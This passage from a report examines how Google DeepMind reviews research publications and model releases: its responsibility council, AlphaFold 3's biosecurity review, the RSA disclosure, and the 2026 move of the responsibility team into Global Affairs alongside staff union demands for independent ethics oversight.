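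His account is the best first-hand one of publication review at the laboratory since the merger, because he put his name to it and was describing his own work. However, he does not mention the council or identify any paper that he had to change or abandon. Security papers are also the most likely to draw objections about hazards, so safety concerns may explain some of the difficulty.

Carlini wrote that he had published only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He was a well-known researcher who could easily find another job, and he went straight to Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors. A new employee with the same paper might have given up after the second round of objections. That paper would not appear in a count of refusals, because nobody would have formally refused it.

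Contracts may help explain why few of his colleagues have told similar stories. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relayed a Washington Post report that many DeepMind employees in London had to agree not to disparage the company in order to be hired. Dozens of employees joined a discussion about the agreements, and some openly criticised them. Whether Google could or would enforce the terms is doubtful, but one employee told the Post that the purpose was "to basically intimidate people". An author who thinks the company blocked a paper for bad reasons can hardly say so publicly without criticising the company.

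### AlphaFold 3

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web in 2025 that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. DeepMind had already been less open with AlphaFold 3 a year earlier.

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, whereas the version that DeepMind's old committee considered mainly predicted the shapes of proteins. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, explains the company's safety work and was published on the day of the launch in May 2024. According to this account, staff from the Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment with the AlphaFold team and outside experts. The council then reviewed it and "provided further feedback on the release".

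This is the clearest public example of the council reviewing a named piece of scientific research. Griffin and colleagues add that the council had worked closely with the research teams since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021. This is further evidence that the company regards the council and the old committee as the same group.

Across the AlphaFold project, the company consulted more than 50 experts in subjects including virology, DNA synthesis and national security. To judge the danger of AlphaFold 3, staff compared it with what a wrongdoer could already use. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 200,000 structures determined by experiment, some of them from viruses and other pathogens, and other programs for predicting structures were available. Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model did not bring a "material uplift in risk" compared with the best of these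 programs.

They also distinguished AlphaFold 3 from tools that design new proteins, much as Ewan Birney had distinguished the earlier version from drug discovery programs.

Comparing a new model with existing tools is sensible, but the comparison becomes easier to pass each time someone releases a better tool. Suppose five laboratories each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each could truthfully report that its model made little difference, even though the fifth was much more dangerous than anything available before the first. A reviewer could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2020.

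Google DeepMind gave scientists free access to most of AlphaFold 3's capabilities through AlphaFold Server, a website where they could enter a sequence and receive a prediction. The website blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial of screening methods that more powerful models might need, and did not claim that AlphaFold 3 was unsafe without it. They did not say who proposed the block, so it is unclear whether it came from the council's feedback.

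The bigger restriction was on the code, which Google DeepMind withheld when it published the AlphaFold 3 paper and released later. Griffin and colleagues do not cite danger as a reason for this, though they mention, as a security measure, that the company stored and ran the model on Google's own systems. There is a reasonable safety argument for withholding code, because a company can screen requests on its own website but not what people do with software on their own computers. That argument is less convincing here because Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model could be safely released.

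Alphabet also had a commercial interest in the model because it owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company whose competitors could have used the code. A commercial motive is therefore plausible, but this is an inference, and both motives could have led to the same decision. It is also unclear who decided to leave the code out, or whether the council knew of the plan when it gave its feedback.

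### The weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting data and verifying digital signatures. Its strength depends partly on key length, and some systems still use old, short 1024-bit keys. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack these keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

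A weakness in old RSA keys is harder to disclose than a fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI could repair its chatbot centrally, and the researchers knew whom to contact. Old RSA keys may be in equipment owned by many organisations, some of which do not know they have them. Google DeepMind could not have warned every owner privately, and a public warning also reaches attackers. But owners do not need to understand the attack to protect themselves by switching to longer keys. That is a good argument for announcing the danger early and being more careful about disclosing the method.

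It is unclear whether Google DeepMind warned particular organisations beforehand, how much of the method it held back, or who approved the announcement. There is no known public statement that the council reviewed it. The findings were also good publicity for Google's agents, so anyone who objected to publication on safety grounds would probably have been arguing against the company's commercial interest.

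### Three readings of the council's authority

The council might only give advice on papers. It might be able to stop a paper on hazard grounds, even though managers handle the commercial ones. Or its objection might send the paper to senior executives, who then decide. These readings differ only when the authors and the council disagree:

| Reading | If the authors accept the council's view | If the authors reject it |
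|---|---|---|
| Advice only | They change the paper and publish | They can publish anyway, provided their managers agree |
| Power to stop a paper on hazard grounds | They change the paper and publish | The paper stays unpublished |
| Referral to senior executives | They change the paper and publish | The paper waits until an executive decides |

The AlphaFold 3 case does not show whether the council can refuse publication or only advise on it, because nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone disagreed. The word "feedback" and the company's 2023 statement that the council makes recommendations both fit an advisory role better. But a council with the power to refuse would also give feedback most of the time.

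The commercial cases show that people other than the council could delay or stop a paper, so a refusal at Google DeepMind does not necessarily involve the council. They are much weaker evidence of what happens to a dangerous paper, because a company could sensibly let research managers decide when to publish a new training technique and still give the council the last word on a paper about pathogens.

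No dangerous paper is known to have been blocked, or published with details withheld, at the council's request, though one would expect such cases if the council has the power to require this. The closest case is the block on viral sequences in AlphaFold Server, which restricted a website rather than a paper. As with the old committee, the lack of known refusals is only weak evidence that there were none. Google DeepMind's December 2025 statement that the council helps implement protective measures does not mention publication.

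Referral to executives is plausible because Google has used it elsewhere, for instance in its Responsible AI Council, which took difficult cases involving models. A former researcher described reviews with senior staff to the Washington Post, which shows that papers could also reach a high level, but those reviews were part of Google's response to ChatGPT. Carlini's complaint about DeepMind's leadership is also consistent with referral, although he does not suggest that the council sent his papers to them.

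Any dispute escalated today would probably reach Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over operational control of the laboratory from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, according to Nolan.

In practice, a power to advise may work much like a power to refer disputes upwards. If the council advises against a paper and the head of the research team disagrees, one of them will presumably ask someone more senior to decide. Few authors would lightly ignore Lila Ibrahim, one of the council's chairs, who is also the laboratory's chief operating officer. But unless the paper has to wait for the decision, its authors could post it online immediately, and a later ruling in the council's favour would come too late to stop them.

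Of the three readings, the one with the most support is that the council gives advice and senior people then discuss the matter informally, mainly because the company's own wording suggests this. But almost all the evidence concerns models and one scientific release. One reliable account of a paper that its authors published despite the council's opposition would be more informative than all of this evidence.

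### What authors can do about a refusal

Google DeepMind appears not to have published an appeal process for authors. Its public documents do not show whether authors can see the objections to their paper, learn who made them, answer them in person or ask for a second opinion. Gebru asked Google for similar things in 2020.

Researchers have relied on informal methods instead. Carlini pushed until his papers were approved, others spoke anonymously to journalists, and some left. According to ITdaily, one anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", because scientists are judged largely on their papers when they look for a new job.

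Departures put some pressure on the company. In 2023 Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan reported. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Competitors were also offering very high salaries, and staff complained of low morale, so the rules were at most one cause among several. Still, managers now have to consider whether a sought-after scientist will resign if they refuse a paper, which protects famous authors much more than others.

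### An invented paper on a biology model

Suppose a Google DeepMind team builds a model that designs proteins to attach to a chosen part of the body. Drug researchers would find it useful, but someone might adapt it to design toxins. The team wants to publish a paper and the code. Each step below is marked as documented by the company, reported by the press, or unknown.

1. **Assessment: documented.** The team describes its plans to the Responsible Development and Innovation staff. They notice that the model can design proteins as well as predict them, and write an Ethics and Safety Assessment with the team, as their colleagues did for AlphaFold 3.

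2. **Outside advice: documented for AlphaFold, unknown as a general rule.** The staff ask virologists and security specialists how much the model would help a wrongdoer. One of them warns that it performs well on a family of toxins. The company consulted more than 50 experts on AlphaFold, but a smaller project might get three, or none.

3. **The council's review: documented, apart from the paper itself.** The council reads the assessment and gives feedback. Say it recommends removing toxins from the training data and offering the model only through a website that screens requests. It is unknown whether members would also read the draft paper, which might explain how to put the toxins back.

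4. **Permission to publish: reported.** The authors seek approval from several people. It is unknown who they are, in what order they read the paper, and whether anyone shows them the council's feedback. If nobody does, they might approve a passage that the council would have wanted to cut.

5. **A commercial delay: reported for generative AI, unknown for biology.** A manager may call the paper strategic and hold it for six months, since Alphabet has its own drug discovery company. The authors may find it difficult to tell this delay from one imposed for safety.

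6. **A disagreement over the code: unknown.** The authors argue that other scientists cannot check their results without the code, and the council still wants to keep it back. No public document explains who decides, whether the authors can appeal, or whether they must wait in the meantime.

7. **Release of the model: documented in general, unknown for this model.** Google says that the Launch Review forum approves model releases. That rule appears in a passage about its frontier models, and a specialised tool for biologists might follow another route. If the forum did approve the website, the authors would still need a separate answer about their paper.

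8. **Submission: unknown.** The authors finally send the paper to a journal without the code. They might tell the editors that they left it out for safety, for commercial reasons or for both, but it is unclear whether the company would let them choose the wording.

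## The move of the responsibility team to Google's Global Affairs, August to December 2026

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily management as a senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

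Google published the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff that day. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* says that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, "Frontier AI research" and the teams behind the Gemini app. He is therefore responsible both for researchers who might find faults in Gemini and for a product that would suffer if they published those faults. Hassabis had a similar conflict of interest as chief executive.

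Hassabis still has an advisory role. He told staff he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the laboratory's other leaders. Alex Turner doubts the value of such personal influence, and points out in his essay for Transformer that Hassabis was "at the table" for every contract Turner objected to. A formal veto would have passed to the laboratory's next head, but Kavukcuoglu does not inherit the trust that Hassabis built with Pichai.

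*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers thought the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. The missing title may matter less than the engineers feared, since Hassabis had also answered to Pichai.

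Commercial pressure was probably a bigger problem for reviewers at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer told Nolan they had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. A reviewer who asks for two more weeks of tests meets more resistance when a model is already late. Papers may also have become more sensitive. Google DeepMind had reportedly blocked comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, and honest comparisons are more likely to make it look worse when it is behind.

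### The transfer to Global Affairs

About three weeks after the leadership change, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving the responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of the laboratory and into Global Affairs, which runs Google's lobbying and public policy. Drecksler (2026) writes in a summary, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, that Woo had read the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

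Besides preparing documents for committees, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. The tests produce evidence for decisions about releases. The psychological work could easily lead to research papers, including some that would be unwelcome to Google.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears that the team would become worse at detecting threats. DIGITIMES more specifically reported concern about cybersecurity threats in new models.

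According to Drecksler, some members asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and the company turned them down. The requests suggest that these members valued working in the laboratory enough to change jobs. The company's reasons are less clear, though managers may have wanted to keep a team of specialists together, since losing five people who know how to test for biological risks could delay a release. But an expert who has to move against their wishes may leave the company instead.

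Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This is a reasonable argument. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Google's trust and safety department was already in Global Affairs by early 2024, and Google said that April that it was investing more in AI testing there. A specialist who tests whether Gemini would help someone poison another person could learn a lot from colleagues who see what people try to do with Google's products.

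The reply does not address the staff's main worry. When Google moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind in April 2024, it said it wanted them "closer to where the models are built". The responsibility team has lost that closeness, at least on the organisation chart. Google could make up for this by giving the team guaranteed access to models in development and a place in planning meetings.

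Google had earlier moved its Responsible Innovation team into Global Affairs, then split it up less than two years later. The split may have had other causes, but being in that division did not protect the team.

The transfer is well established, because Woo read the email and Google defended the decision. The evidence about morale is weaker, because the accounts of staff concerns appear to come from the same Wall Street Journal report and do not include how many of the 90 objected.

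### The council after the transfer

Helen King, one of the council's two chairs, leads the responsibility team, so she now appears to report outside the laboratory whose work the council reviews. The same is probably true of the staff who help research teams write Ethics and Safety Assessments and then present them to the council. These are inferences from King's job and the team's duties, because the company has not published a list of who moved.

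On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still named Lila Ibrahim and King as co-chairs. The website used the same wording in March, well before the move, so the company may have kept both chairs or may not have updated the page. The page still gives Ibrahim's title as chief operating officer. In August, Pichai and Hassabis did not announce any change to her job or mention the council.

The council probably still meets under the same two chairs, who now belong to different parts of Google. In 2023 the company said Google DeepMind's senior leaders made up the council. King would now be an exception, unless the company has changed the membership rules.

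The move may change how people settle disagreements about publication. Before August, if King thought a paper was dangerous and the head of a research group wanted to publish it, Hassabis could decide because he managed both. Kavukcuoglu manages only one of them. Their lowest shared manager may now be Pichai, who will rarely have time for an argument about one paper. Unless the company has agreed on another way to settle such disputes, the research group has an advantage because it holds the draft.

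But King may also find it easier to tell Kavukcuoglu that a release plan is inadequate. If she reports to Global Affairs, he presumably no longer sets her budget or decides on her promotion, so she would have less reason to worry about her own position.

Google has not publicly explained which review rules apply to the responsibility team's papers after the move. The council reviews "Google DeepMind's research". A study of how chatbots affect lonely people clearly fit that description when its authors worked in the laboratory, but after the move it might count as Global Affairs research. The council might still review it by custom, or the authors might need permission from managers in their new division.

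Google does not appear to have moved the power to approve model releases, which it gave to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum in February. If the forum still has that power, the people who approve releases remain within Google DeepMind, though many of those who test models and advise on them now work outside it.

### Independence from model builders and from lobbyists

Companies often separate people who check work from people who do it. A bank's risk managers, for example, should not depend on its traders for their bonuses, because they would then have a reason to overlook a bad trade. Similarly, staff who test Gemini can be more candid if they don't report to the person responsible for launching it on time. The move may have made the responsibility team more independent in this respect.

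It has also become more exposed to the interests of lobbyists, who try to persuade governments to adopt policies that suit the company. A damaging study by their own colleagues makes that harder. For example, if two members of the team found that teenagers who talk to Gemini every night become more withdrawn, just as legislators were considering limits on chatbots for children, a manager in Global Affairs might want to delay publication until after the vote. The findings would not help anyone commit a crime, so there would be little reason to withhold them as hazardous.

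These interests could have a different effect on model releases. If Gemini helped someone carry out an attack, Google's lobbyists would have to explain it to politicians, so they have some reason to support caution even when a product manager is impatient. Global Affairs might therefore be more supportive of people who want to delay a risky model than of people who want to publish embarrassing results. This is a guess based on the division's incentives, and no known case since September tests it.

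Losing access could do more damage than either kind of pressure, because reviewers cannot give early advice on a project they have not heard of. A tester inside the laboratory might hear over lunch that a Gemini team is training a model to remember conversations for years, and could point out the privacy risks before the design is fixed. If the tester worked in another division, they might not learn about the project until the model's final checks.

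Formal tests should limit the damage from the move for major models, because Google has committed to testing them for severe risks and someone has to give the testers access before a release. No comparable public rule requires authors to show draft papers to the responsibility team. If the team learns about risky papers mainly through colleagues, it, and therefore the council, could miss more of them after the move. The move would make little difference if authors have to declare every paper through an internal system that works the same way wherever the reviewers are based.

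Whether the move weakens review therefore depends mostly on practical arrangements that Google has not made public. The team would have a fair chance of doing its job well if its members kept their access to unreleased models and could take concerns directly to the council. Without these, greater distance from Gemini's managers would help little, because reviewers can't object to work they don't know about.

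Google's decision in September to limit access to Gemini 4 Argon is poor evidence of how review works under the new arrangement, because staff must have done much of the testing for that decision before they changed divisions, and the council's role in the decision is unknown.

### Employees' demands for independent review

In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London had already asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the company to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an ethics oversight body independent of management, and give them the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

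The right to refuse would protect an engineer who did not want to work on a military project, but the project could continue if others were willing. An independent body might have the power to stop it. Public accounts of the union's demands leave out who would appoint the body, whether Google would have to obey it, and whether authors could appeal to it over a blocked paper.

The campaign grew out of anger about military work. Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April allowed the US military to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly dismissed the restrictions in the contract as "meaningless weasel words", according to Nolan. The text that Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives some support to this view. It says the military "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight,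 but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

Turner also asks how anyone at Google can weigh benefits against risks, as the AI Principles require, if the customer for a classified contract will not reveal what it is doing with the model. Google could answer that reviewers often judge general-purpose tools without knowing every use. But reviewers can normally look for misuse afterwards and change their minds, which is much harder when the use is secret.

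Turner's proposal for a review board failed without anyone rejecting it. In April, Hassabis asked him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the plan. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked it but told him he would not hear back for months. He then offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff did not reply. Google signed the Pentagon agreement before the end of the month. Turner acknowledges there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

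The plan included safeguards that would also be useful in reviewing papers. Members could not judge their own deals, and the board could delay a contract by at most 10 days, so it could not block one by failing to answer. But under Turner's plan, Google's chief scientist would appoint the board, and Jeff Dean, who held that post, announced his departure in August. If Google had adopted the plan in April, the board would have lost its main protector within four months.

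Google's withdrawal from the drone contest in February shows why the council's influence could be hard to trace. Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If Google blocked a paper and gave its author an equally bland reason, neither the author nor anyone outside the company would know that ethics reviewers had been involved.

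On 19 May, DeepMind's leaders refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to continue talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that the company had treated the matter as a "box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". Both remarks come from a Wired report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

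It is unclear how many of the people who write or review papers the union would represent. Bot Mutiny describes about 1,000 employees in "product-focused roles", which might exclude many research scientists. In early December, Steinhorn put the number at 1,200 London employees and expected a vote soon (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Members of the responsibility team might not qualify now that they belong to Global Affairs.

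Winning a ballot would not by itself create an ethics body. When a union gains recognition through the UK's statutory procedure, the employer normally has to bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, and can refuse to discuss anything else. The unions could still press for independent review, particularly if Google feared losing more staff, but their published demands do not mention the right to publish research.
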